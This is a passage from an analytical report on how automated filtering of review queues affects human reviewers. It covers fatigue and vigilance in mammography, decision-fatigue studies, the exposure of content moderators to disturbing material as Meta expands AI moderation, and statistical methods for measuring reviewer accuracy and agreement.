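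Readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they used opposite orders and 0.87% when they used the same order. The researchers had hoped to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points, so a benefit of that size is unlikely. Recall rates and disagreements between readers did not differ significantly in the trial either.

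Reversing the order probably failed because individual readers found cancers at the same rate throughout a batch, so there was no decline to offset. They did recall fewer women as they went on. But a typical batch had only about 35 women, and reading 40 women's mammograms takes 20 to 30 minutes, which may be too short for vigilance to fade.

The 2024 analysis addressed this by joining batches when the reader took a break of less than 20 minutes between them. It also counted cancers diagnosed within three years of a negative screen, to estimate how many the readers had missed. The hit rate did not fall over as many as 200 consecutive women, which took most readers more than two hours. The recall rate dropped from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the average reading time from 74 to 55 seconds.

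Taylor-Phillips and colleagues think that readers gradually adopted a more conservative criterion and a lower quitting threshold, much as people do when targets are rare. A more conservative criterion would normally make readers miss some cancers, but they suggest that readers start out so willing to recall women that the ones they later stop recalling have only minimal signs of cancer.

The 2024 article describes a less reassuring study from Norway, in which 148 radiologists' detection of cancer fell by about 5% over the first 100 cases, while their false alarms fell by 19%. Faster reading accounted for an estimated 17% of the fall in detection. Norwegian radiologists spent less time on each case than English readers, so they may have had less time to spare.

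Neither study shows what would happen in a queue of ambiguous scans with an hourly quota. More than 99% of the women in the English study had no cancer detected at screening, and the readers set their own pace. They could also stop when they felt tired, so the results for long sessions come from readers who chose to carry on. Pace may be the more important difference. In a study cited by the 2024 article, 22 airport baggage screeners showed little sign of a vigilance decrement at low or medium workloads but developed one when the workload was high.

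### Long shifts and busy periods

Radiologists seem to make more mistakes late in long shifts. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees working shifts of more than ten hours. Their reports had major discrepancies with the final interpretation in 2% of cases from the last two hours, compared with 1% earlier in the shift. In a study of about 2.9 million examinations, major discrepancies were more common in longer and busier shifts, and towards the end of a shift. Both studies were observational, so differences in the patients or the time of day could explain part of the pattern.

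Feeling tired does not always make readers less accurate. In *Take a break*, experienced readers examined 40 breast tomosynthesis cases, with a higher proportion of cancers than in ordinary screening. After the session, 44% of readers without breaks reported greater fatigue, compared with 33% of those with breaks. Readers without breaks also blinked more slowly, but there was no evidence of a difference in accuracy. The cases were closer to a filtered queue than an ordinary screening list is, but 40 cases make a short session. The researchers also did not assign breaks entirely at random, since the first 20 participants all had them.

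Heavy load can change decisions without any build-up of fatigue. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger et al., 2026) used emergency department records to compare the same doctors under different cognitive loads. Under high load, doctors ordered more tests overall but fewer of the uncommon, targeted ones, and they were less certain of the diagnosis. They also admitted 28% more patients when their load was in the top tenth than when it was in the bottom tenth, for similar patients. Overloaded reviewers might likewise refer more cases for further checks, which would look like a more liberal criterion.

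### The parole judges

The best-known evidence for decision fatigue comes from Israeli parole boards. In 2011, Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso analysed 1,112 rulings and found that the share of favourable ones fell from about 65% at the start of a session to almost zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a food break. They suggested that mental depletion may have led judges to refuse parole because it was the easier option.

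Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of cases was not random. People involved in the hearings told them that prisoners without a lawyer, who are less likely to get parole, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the downward trend remained after they took legal representation into account.

In *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, Glöckner (2016) showed that a judge who never tired could produce a similar pattern. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2. A judge who wants to finish before lunch might postpone any case that looks too long for the remaining time. With five minutes left, only 12% of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46% of the unfavourable ones. The last rulings before the break would therefore be mostly refusals, and the postponed cases would raise the share of favourable rulings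 at the start of the next session.

This explanation requires judges to guess roughly how long a case will take, but Danziger and colleagues said the boards did not know the details in advance. When Glöckner removed this foresight from the simulation, the decline disappeared. A decline returned when he also dropped the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original researchers had done, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. The simulations show only that the pattern could have arisen without fatigue.

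The size of the original effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner calculates a standardised difference of 1.96, more than twice the usual cutoff for a large effect. When 23 laboratories jointly tested mental depletion, the average effect was 0.04. In *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022) found only a modest decline in release rates before lunch in a large city court.

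The dispute matters for automation because people often cite the "hungry judge" to justify automated decision aids in law, as Chatziathanasiou's *Beware the Lure of Narratives* points out. Glöckner's argument also applies to review queues. If removing a post takes longer than leaving it up, and moderators can postpone cases that look time-consuming, their records will show fewer removals before breaks even if their judgement never changes.

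### Recent tests of decision fatigue

Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for decision fatigue in nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs care on a five-point scale. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would give higher ratings and would more often choose their own most common rating for that type of complaint. A journal accepted the study plan before the researchers had access to the data, which limited their freedom to look for a favourable result.

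Their main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlapped. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for an average of 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for about half an hour and taken four. Both groups received calls from the same pool in an essentially random order. Across 9,648 calls, the two groups' ratings were nearly the same. A second comparison, of calls just before and just after breaks, also showed no sign of decision fatigue. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect.

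Andersson and colleagues also found that nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 in the morning and 19.3% at around 6 in the evening. Comparing ratings by time of day alone could have misled them into seeing decision fatigue, because different kinds of patients may call later in the day, when other clinics are closed.

The same problem affects *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* (Gutman, Eskenazi Anoshi and colleagues, 2026), a study of about two million visits to Israeli army clinics. Between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m., the share of visits that ended with sick leave fell from 12.4% to 8.0%, and emergency referrals rose from 2.3% to 3.0%. Gutman and colleagues attribute these trends to decision fatigue, but soldiers who feel too ill to work may come in early. Antibiotic prescriptions and spinal X-rays, which the researchers chose because earlier studies had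 linked them to decision fatigue, showed no consistent trend.

The Swedish study is stronger evidence because it compared tired and fresh nurses at the same time of day. It is evidence against a large, general effect of repeated decisions, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The nurses handled only about 21 calls in a typical shift, with nearly five minutes between calls for notes and other tasks. A reviewer who decides a difficult case every minute has far less time to recover.

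### Could harder queues improve attention?

Removing easy cases might make reviewers more attentive. The protocol for the English trial, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, describes screen reading as "repetitive and frequently intellectually unchallenging". Boredom may contribute to the mind wandering that laboratory researchers have linked to missed rare targets. But English readers kept finding cancers at the same rate through long lists of mostly normal mammograms, so removing easy cases may do little to improve the attention of experienced people who control their own pace. Less experienced or less motivated reviewers could benefit more.

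*Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) offers competing predictions of the job in 2035. Beger, who works for the equipment maker GE HealthCare, expects only ambiguous, rare or high-stakes scans to reach radiologists, and expects the work to be harder. The three note that nobody has documented whether the time AI saves goes to complex cases.

None of the studies described here compared an all-hard queue with a mixed one at equal total effort. An experiment could give one group 60 hard cases and another group 40 of those cases mixed with 70 easy ones, which would take each group 70 minutes at the speeds in the opening example. If the mixed group did better on the 40 shared cases, the easy cases probably served as rests. If it did worse, the easy cases may have dulled attention. Equal time may not mean equal effort, so the researchers would also need to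 measure how tired people became. They would have to keep prevalence the same in both groups, or a change in criterion could be mistaken for fatigue.

### Routing that adapts to the reviewer

Some researchers have designed software that accounts for a reviewer's fatigue when choosing which cases to send her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a system that models a person's accuracy as a function of how much work she has already done and limits her workload.

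In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) use a more flexible system, which passes a case to a person when it estimates that the person is currently at least as likely to be right as the software. One version learns how accuracy usually changes during a session and tracks whether the person's recent answers were correct. The flexibility seems useful because people don't all drift in the same direction. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop in which radiologists raised more false alarms late in the morning than early, whereas the English readers raised fewer as they went on.

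In simulations with everyday photographs, the researchers copied the accuracy patterns of three real annotators. For the annotator whose accuracy fell most sharply, the new system was right on 93.7% of images, compared with 90.4% for a system that ignored time. When the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, the gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points. The smallest gain could be due to chance, since each annotator had given only 200 answers. The system also did better with simulated readers of chest X-rays and simulated moderators of hate speech, but the researchers had exaggerated the radiologists' drift to make the methods easier to compare.

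No live reviewers took part. The simulated experts' accuracy depended only on their position in the sequence, so a run of hard cases tired them no more than a run of easy ones. In a real queue, the routing would affect reviewers' fatigue. The system also needs someone to check at least some of the reviewer's answers, although withholding this feedback in the photograph simulations worsened results by less than half a percentage point. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use records of reviewers' performance to monitor individual workers.

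When a reviewer tires, the system gives more decisions to the software. That is a poor solution for a queue of cases the software could not settle with confidence. Mou and colleagues suggest extending the method to several reviewers, so that the system could send a difficult case to whoever is most reliable at the time.

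## Concentrated exposure to disturbing material in moderation queues

A system that sends each difficult post to whichever moderator judges it best could send most of the violent videos to the same few people. An ordinary filter may also increase the amount of disturbing material each remaining moderator sees, even if it reduces the total that people see.

### How a moderation pipeline sorts posts

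Large platforms usually start by calculating a short code, called a hash, from each uploaded image or video and comparing it with the hashes of files that moderators have already judged to break the rules. If the hashes match, the platform can block the upload, and nobody has to view the same material again.

Classifiers score new posts for particular kinds of violation, and the platform uses each post's score to decide whether to delete it, leave it up or send it to a person. Language models increasingly do this work too. According to TechRound, Meta reported in early 2025 that such models were already removing posts from review queues when they were highly confident the posts were harmless.

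User reports bring in posts that the software missed, along with many that someone merely disliked. Appeals bring back posts that the platform has already removed, so a moderator may have to watch a graphic video that software had deleted.

| Step | Disturbing posts that people see | Disturbing share of their queue |
|---|---|---|
| Matching known files | Fewer | Usually lower |
| Deleting graphic posts automatically | Fewer | Usually lower |
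| Clearing harmless posts automatically | About the same | Higher |
| User reports | More | Depends on what users report |
| Appeals | More | Depends on which removals users contest |

Disturbing posts don't always break the rules. News footage of a massacre, for example, may be allowed. Spam does break the rules but upsets nobody, so if software deletes all of it, violations can become rarer in the queue while the share of distressing posts rises. A platform that tracks only the share of violations would miss that rise.

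### Total exposure and exposure per person

Suppose 100 moderators each review 100 posts a day, of which 20 are disturbing. Together they see 2,000 disturbing posts and 8,000 others. The platform then installs software that settles 800 of the disturbing posts and 7,200 of the others. Only 20 moderators are kept to review the rest.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts reviewed by people each day | 10,000 | 2,000 |
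| Disturbing posts among them | 2,000 | 1,200 |
| Moderators | 100 | 20 |
| Disturbing posts per moderator | 20 | 60 |

Total exposure falls by 40%, but exposure per person triples. In general:

change in exposure per person = share of disturbing posts still sent to people / share of moderators kept

In this example, the ratio is 0.6/0.2, or 3. With 60 moderators, each would still see 20 disturbing posts a day, so the increase comes from the staffing decision as much as from the software. If the remaining posts are harder and the platform allows twice as long for each, it needs 40 moderators, each of whom sees 30 disturbing posts a day.

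Whether the new arrangement does less harm overall depends on how harm grows with exposure. If harm is proportional to the number of disturbing posts a person sees, total harm falls by 40%. If it grows with the square of that number, total harm rises by 80%, because a few people now see many more of these posts. If seeing 20 a day already does nearly as much harm as seeing 60, total harm falls by almost 80%, because 80 people no longer see any.

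### Automation at Meta and TikTok in 2026

In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that have supplied moderators.

Meta said the AI would take on work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", which should lower moderators' total exposure. Meta reserves other decisions for people, including appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement. Some of the worst material on the platform probably leads to such reports, so the remaining moderators could still review a very unpleasant mix of cases.

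The plan may be moving faster than the announcement suggested. According to a June 2026 Financial Times report, summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and Meta wanted them to handle 90% of requests for certain types of content by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026) covers the same report in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, but the headline is misleading because the 90% refers to review tasks, not staff.

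It is hard to tell how many moderators have lost their jobs. The Straits Times' *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (2026) reports that Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in the spring, a tenth of its workforce, but these cuts covered the whole company. In April, Covalen, a Dublin contractor that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, said around 700 jobs were at risk, according to Eurofound, an EU agency that tracks redundancies. The Journal reports 720, more than 500 of them in AI annotation (labelling data). More than 1,000 Kenyan annotators lost their jobs when Meta ended another contract, according to RMIT's *The Repost* (2026). Cuts to annotation don't by themselves raise exposure in the moderation queue, so these totals can't go into the formula above.

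Employees have objected to the speed of the change. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), which recounts interviews from the Guardian, they describe "skeleton teams", some with only half or two-thirds of their former staff. They say the AI misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and wrongly removes posts, and that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. An insider quoted by the Financial Times also thought such a rapid rollout had too little oversight, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

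Meta rejects the criticism. It told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more actual violations. It also said that users can appeal. It denies that saving money is the main motive.

Both sides could be right about accuracy. If people make 100 mistakes on a set of posts, 13% fewer would be 87, and those 87 could be concentrated in a few languages or in sarcastic posts. Meta did not break down the mistakes in its statement. It said in March that the systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how well they work in each language. The 13% figure also doesn't measure how much disturbing material the remaining moderators see.

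The TikTok figures given earlier aren't enough to answer that question either. They imply that people were involved in about 6 million removals in the first half of 2026, but they leave out posts that moderators watched and left up. They also don't show how many moderators shared the work or how many of the posts were disturbing.

### How exposure relates to distress

The most useful evidence on frequency comes from *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025). It surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company that moderates content for the entertainment industry. The moderators answered questionnaires about psychological distress, general wellbeing and secondary trauma (trauma symptoms from witnessing other people's suffering).

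Among the moderators, 24% had moderate to severe distress and 29% had low wellbeing. Their average distress score was 10.7 on a scale from 0 to 40, compared with 4.7 in a general-population study that Spence and DeMarco cite. Moderators differ from the general population in age, country and other ways, so the job may not explain the whole gap.

Moderators also reported how often they saw content they found distressing, and 29% saw it every day. After adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job, this group scored 4.5 points higher on distress than those who saw such content weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it less often. On secondary trauma, scored from 17 to 85, the differences were 8.7 and 8.9 points. General wellbeing did not differ significantly.

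Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect: more exposure goes with more symptoms. But by subtraction, the weekly or monthly group scored only about 0.2 points higher than the least exposed group on both measures. Nearly all of the difference is between daily exposure and less frequent exposure. If exposure causes the symptoms, a filter that turns weekly exposure into daily exposure could do moderators real harm. The survey can't show whether 60 disturbing posts a day are worse than 20, because moderators who saw either number would have given the same answer.

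The direction of cause is also uncertain. The question was about content that moderators found distressing, so someone who was already anxious or depressed might count posts that a colleague with an identical queue would forget, and therefore report more exposure. Counts from the platform's logs, with a separate rating of how graphic each post was, would avoid this problem.

Two earlier surveys by the same research group found similar patterns, with 35% of moderators in the moderate-to-severe range. Anyone who saw those surveys online could respond. People traumatised by their work may have been more likely to take part, or too distressed to want to think about it. The researchers could not determine how many people had declined or confirm that every respondent was a moderator. Such surveys can show that some moderators are suffering, but not what proportion.

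The newer survey's high response rate largely solves that problem for one company, but people who had already quit could not take part. If the most distressed moderators leave first, any survey of current staff will make the job look safer than it is. The average participant had been in the role for less than two years.

In *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, a contractor where the researchers also work. The moderators' main job was to review highly graphic material, and all were offered resilience training during working hours. On a scale from 10 to 50, their average secondary traumatic stress was 21.1 in the first three months of employment, 21.5 after five to ten months and 21.2 after 11 to 16 months. Burnout rose from 17.5 to 18.0, and resilience fell slightly.

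These results are mildly reassuring, but only 131 of the 311 provided data at the last stage. Some may have left, while others had not been there long enough or didn't answer. Based on the published averages, the 131 started with an average stress score of 20.2 and the other 180 with about 21.8, so the people missing at the end were somewhat more stressed from the beginning. TaskUs also screens applicants for psychological traits that might put them at risk, so the stable scores describe a selected group.

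None of these studies measured exposure before and after a platform introduced a filter. Spence and DeMarco argue that AI filtering does little to protect moderators because they still must review what it flags, but did not test this. A platform could test it by giving the filter to some teams a few months before others. The platform would need to count the disturbing posts each moderator saw, measure symptoms in both groups, and keep following moderators who left the job.

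### Blurring, greyscale and muted sound

Meta lets moderators blur images or view them in greyscale, which is meant to make them less upsetting. Some early results were encouraging. *HateBuffer* (2025), an article about softening hateful text, cites a study in which moderators felt less distress when they could blur images and reveal parts as needed.

The results for working moderators are mixed. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht et al., 2026) describes an earlier trial in which moderators reviewed unmodified images for two weeks and then modified ones for another two. Positive mood improved among the 76 who switched to greyscale but worsened among the 37 who switched to blurring, who found the blur frustrating. Negative mood did not change in either group. Everyone saw the unmodified images first, so people may have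 felt better because they expected the new format to help.

Lewitzka and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to image formats. In their first study, 309 online participants, few of whom had moderation experience, judged 32 images against rules modelled on Facebook's. Most of the images were unpleasant, such as pictures of dead bodies or cruelty to animals. One group saw the images unchanged, one saw them in greyscale and one saw them blurred. Everyone then read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came back to mind.

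Neither format helped. Mood and anxiety worsened by about the same amount in all three groups, and the data were roughly 17 to 25 times as likely if format had no effect as if it had some effect. The number of intrusive memories did not differ significantly either. People who saw blurred images reported trying hard to imagine the missing details, which might explain why blurring didn't help.

In the second study, 365 people chose their own format, and 70% chose unchanged images, mostly because they wanted to judge accurately. The 110 who chose grey or blurred images believed this had softened the impact, yet their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's. They also rated their intrusive memories as more distressing, perhaps because more sensitive people had chosen the modified images. A company that evaluates such tools by asking moderators whether they help could easily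 get the wrong answer.

The experiments don't rule out benefits for professionals who see far worse images for eight hours a day. They also used a fixed blur, whereas in an earlier experiment, mock moderators who could adjust the blur on each image with a slider ended in a better mood than those who saw unblurred images. Control over what they saw may have mattered more than the blur itself.

### Does blurring cost accuracy?

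Lewitzka and colleagues found that blurring images or turning them grey reduced accuracy very little. In the first study, participants flagged an average of 13.6 of the 14 images that clearly broke the rules when the images were unchanged, 13.5 when they were blurred and 13.4 when they were grey.

But the study was poorly suited to detecting a loss of accuracy. Lewitzka and colleagues had chosen those 14 images because nearly everyone agreed on them in every format, and they replaced or adjusted any image that people could not recognise through the blur. They also excluded participants who got more than three of the 14 wrong and, in the first study, anyone who wrongly flagged even one of eight harmless images. So the results provide no evidence about false alarms and little about misses on difficult posts. They describe the accuracy check as exploratory.

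Filtered queues contain fewer images that everyone agrees on. To decide whether a dark patch is blood or whether a weapon is a toy, a moderator may need the colour or detail that protective tools such as blurring remove. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023) warns that blurring often hides information needed to understand an image. A moderator who has to remove the blur from most posts gets little protection and loses time on each one she unblurs.

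Muting a video can also hide the violation, such as a spoken threat. But screams may be the worst part of a violent video, and a moderator often doesn't need them to recognise the violence. *AURA* (2024) lists muting among the measures researchers have explored, along with greyscale and control over a video's speed. None of the studies described here tested muting on its own, so its benefit is plausible but unproven.

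### Rotation, exposure limits and counselling

Spence and DeMarco recommend rotating moderators between types of content and requiring breaks. They cite research from other jobs with high exposure but did not test either measure.

Rotation spreads exposure across moderators but does not reduce the total. In the example above, 20 moderators who take turns on the worst posts still see an average of 60 disturbing posts a day each. The average falls only if the platform brings in people from other work. Adding 40 people to the rotation would lower it to 20, but three times as many people would see such posts. Rotation does even out the load when a few specialists would otherwise get all the violent material. It could also give people days without such material, which might help if daily exposure is what matters.

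A limit on exposure protects each person more reliably, but it requires enough staff. If the platform allowed 20 disturbing posts per person per day, its 20 moderators could review 400 of the 1,200. The other 800 would have to wait, stay online or go back to the software that could not settle them with confidence. The platform therefore has to account for the limit when it decides how many moderators to keep.

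The evidence that counselling helps moderators is weak but not entirely negative. In the survey by Spence and DeMarco, the 68% of moderators who used their company's wellbeing services had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma than the rest, but the two groups did not differ significantly in distress or general wellbeing. About 61% of participants said the services made them feel valued or heard, and 40% thought the services had improved their mental health. The comparison could hide a benefit if the most distressed moderators are the most likely to seek help, or exaggerate one if healthier moderators find it easier to attend.

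Moderators who worried about confidentiality had clearly more distress and secondary trauma. Again, either could cause the other, but a moderator who thinks her manager will hear what she tells a counsellor has good reason to say little. The resilience training at TaskUs had no comparison group, so it may not be why stress scores there stayed stable.

Pleasant distractions during breaks don't seem to be enough to relieve moderators' stress. Savio and colleagues cite a study in which moderators saw cute or awe-inspiring pictures and videos between tasks. Moderators with more than two years' experience reported higher stress.

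### Does repeated exposure change what counts as severe?

Some moderators say that the work has made them cynical, detached or desensitised, according to research that Spence and DeMarco cite. Moderators who have become used to seeing torture won't necessarily become more lenient about ordinary violence, because they may feel nothing about a video and still see that it breaks a written rule.

Moderators' standards are most likely to change where the rule leaves room for judgement. One image that Lewitzka and colleagues used shows a knife held to someone's neck. Some people would call that torture, but others would not because there is no visible injury. A moderator who would at first call it torture might no longer do so after a week of much worse images.

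Comparison with the rest of the queue could make a moderator stricter or more lenient, depending on which posts the software has removed, as in prevalence-induced concept change. Emotional numbing might make moderators more lenient in any queue. None of the studies of moderators described here checked whether people judged the same posts differently after months of exposure, so the effect on their decisions is still a guess.

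## Measuring reviewer accuracy when easy cases are gone

An organisation has to measure its reviewers' accuracy to find out whether a filtered queue has changed their judgement. But a filter can change measured accuracy even if nobody's judgement changes. Take a reviewer who is right on 95% of easy cases and 70% of hard ones. If 80% of her cases are easy, her overall accuracy is 90%. If a filter cuts that share to 20%, her overall accuracy drops to 75%. A manager who compared the two figures might send her for retraining, although she judges each case as she did before.

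### Comparing accuracy on the same case mix

Epidemiologists have this problem when they compare death rates in a retirement town and a university town. They calculate a rate for each age group, then work out what each town's overall rate would be if both had the same mix of ages. An organisation can do the same with bands of difficulty:

standardised accuracy = sum over all bands of (band's share of the common mix × accuracy in that band)

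| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Raw accuracy | Accuracy on a half-easy, half-hard mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter (80% easy) | 95% | 70% | 90% | 82.5% |
| After the filter (20% easy), same judgement | 95% | 70% | 75% | 82.5% |
| After the filter (20% easy), better judgement | 97% | 74% | 78.6% | 85.5% |

In the last row, the reviewer has improved on both kinds of case, but her raw accuracy is 11 points lower than before the filter.

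When reviewers have different strengths, the common mix of easy and hard cases used to compare them can change who ranks higher. A reviewer who is right on 98% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones has higher overall accuracy than a colleague with 93% and 75% if 80% of the cases are easy (91% against 89%). She does worse if only 20% are easy (72% against 79%). A manager deciding who should work on the filtered queue should use that queue's mix.

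Two bands may be too few, because standardising removes only part of the difference if the hard cases are harder after the filter than before it. The bands should also come from one fixed version of the software, since retraining it could move cases from one band to another. The organisation should standardise the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately. In the Mirai example, removing the low-scoring mammograms raised both rates without any change in the radiologists' decisions.

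### Spectrum effects

Medical researchers know this problem from evaluating diagnostic tests. In 1978, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein tried to explain why many tests that first seemed promising had proved valueless, in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*. They concluded that a study can make a test look too good if it includes too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. For example, a study that compares only the plainly ill with the plainly healthy leaves out the people who are hardest to classify.

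A filter removes the easy cases and keeps the doubtful ones. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* points out that local referral practices can also narrow the range of patients by removing some before a study begins.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain how this happens in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. Many diseases are defined by a cutoff on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar, and every test has some measurement error, so people close to the cutoff are the most likely to be misclassified. In two simulated populations, each with 20% of people ill, the test had a hit rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5% when many people were near the cutoff, compared with 98% and 1% when fewer were.

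They also give the example of a doctor who wants to use a new test for bacterial infection. One study compares infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and reports a hit rate of 97% and a false-alarm rate of 3%. A study of the general population reports 72% and 8%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have an infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. So if the doctor relied on the first study, adjusting for prevalence alone would give her the wrong answer.

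Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" to the older term "spectrum bias" because performance really does differ between groups. By the same reasoning, 75% correctly describes the reviewer's accuracy on her filtered queue, but comparing it with 90% on a different mix of cases is a mistake.

### Precision, agreement and kappa

Precision, raw agreement and Cohen's kappa change with prevalence even if the cases are no harder. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are targets. Raw agreement is the share of cases on which two reviewers make the same decision, and Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance. The table shows all three measures for two reviewers who each catch 80% of targets and wrongly flag 5% of non-targets, with independent errors. The first three prevalences come from the earlier example queues.

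| Prevalence | Precision | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (software also settles blatant targets) | 9% | 90% | 0.07 |
| 1.0% (no filter) | 14% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 3.2% (software clears non-targets) | 35% | 90% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 94% | 79% | 0.58 |

A supervisor who tracked precision would think the reviewers had improved greatly in the 3.2% queue and worsened in the 0.6% queue. Raw agreement barely changes at low prevalence because reviewers mostly agree that harmless cases are harmless, and even two people who passed every case without looking would agree 100% of the time.

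Kappa has the same form as the measure of error consistency described earlier, but it compares the reviewers' decisions rather than their errors:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if the two reviewers flagged cases at random at their own usual rates, f₁ and f₂, so Pe = f₁ × f₂ + (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂).

Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, include two sets of 100 decisions with the same raw agreement but very different kappas. In terms of a review queue, they look like this:

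| | Both flag | Only first flags | Only second flags | Both pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue A | 45 | 6 | 9 | 40 |
| Queue B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 80 |

The reviewers agree on 85 cases in each queue. In queue A, one flags 51% of cases and the other 54%, so the agreement expected by chance (Pe) is 0.50 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.70. In queue B, they flag 10% and 15%, so Pe is 0.78 and kappa is (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78), or 0.32.

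Many statisticians regard this as a flaw in kappa. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* points out that two experts may both pass most cases because they correctly recognise them as harmless, yet kappa counts that agreement as chance. AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, is 0.70 for queue A and 0.81 for queue B.

Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, recommend AC1 based on a real example. Three people classified 57 medical trials by whether researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was only 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88. However, one person put no trials in the community category and the other two put four and six there, so all three never agreed on a community trial. If community trials were the targets in a review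 queue, an AC1 of 0.88 would be badly misleading.

Reporting agreement on flags and on passes separately is more informative, as Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested in 1990. Agreement on flags is twice the number of cases both reviewers flagged, divided by the total number of flags the two reviewers made. Agreement on passes is calculated the same way. In queue A, agreement is 86% on flags and 84% on passes, while in queue B it is only 40% on flags and 91% on passes. The low kappa for queue B therefore partly reflects a real problem, since the reviewers seldom agree on which cases to flag.

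### When experts disagree about the answer

Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, so measuring accuracy requires an answer key. But experts often disagree on the cases that software can't settle. An organisation that tests its reviewers only on undisputed cases leaves out much of the work they now do.

A common solution is a panel of experts. In *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013) reviewed 81 medical studies that used one. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 had two members and 18 had three. Only 29 of the 81 studies reported how the panel handled disagreements, so readers often can't tell how the panel decided the hardest cases.

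Scoring reviewers by their agreement with a panel favours those who make the same mistakes as its members. If the panel is right on 80% of hard cases, a reviewer who makes exactly the same mistakes scores 100%. A better reviewer, who is right on 90% and whose mistakes are unrelated to the panel's, scores only 74%. This could easily happen if panel members trained the first reviewer and the second learned the work elsewhere.

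The information given to the panel can also distort reviewers' measured accuracy. *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies* describes incorporation bias, which occurs when the result under evaluation helps determine the answer key. If panel members see the software's score and lean towards it, reviewers who follow the software will seem more accurate than they are. But hiding useful information may lead the panel to make more mistakes. *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, the protocol for a trial of bowel scans, describes a compromise in which the panel decides first without the disputed information, then again after seeing it. The trial's researchers considered this too slow for a large study.

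Later outcomes, such as a cancer diagnosis, depend less on experts' opinions, but the original decision often determines who gets a definitive test. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, call one form of this problem differential verification bias. A woman whom a radiologist recalls may have a biopsy that reveals a slow-growing cancer. If the radiologist had not recalled her, the cancer might have gone undetected for years, and the records would list her as healthy. An answer key built from those records favours new reviewers who suspect the same women as the original radiologist.

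A later outcome may also fail to show whether a reviewer's original judgment was correct. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, 13 British and Irish breast specialists looked for atypia (abnormal-looking cells) in ten biopsies on which local groups had failed to agree. Later tissue samples from all ten women were benign, and their next mammograms were normal. These results are good evidence that the women did not have cancer, but they don't establish whether the original biopsies contained atypia. Moderators have even less to go on, because no later event proves that a post was harassment and an appeal only gives them another person's opinion.

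Statistical models can estimate the answers and the reviewers' skill together. These latent-class models treat the true status of each case as unknown. A typical one starts from the majority's answers and estimates each reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate against them. It then uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each case is a target, and repeats both steps until the figures settle:

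odds of a target = [p / (1 − p)] × product over all reviewers of (probability of her answer for a target / probability of her answer for a non-target)

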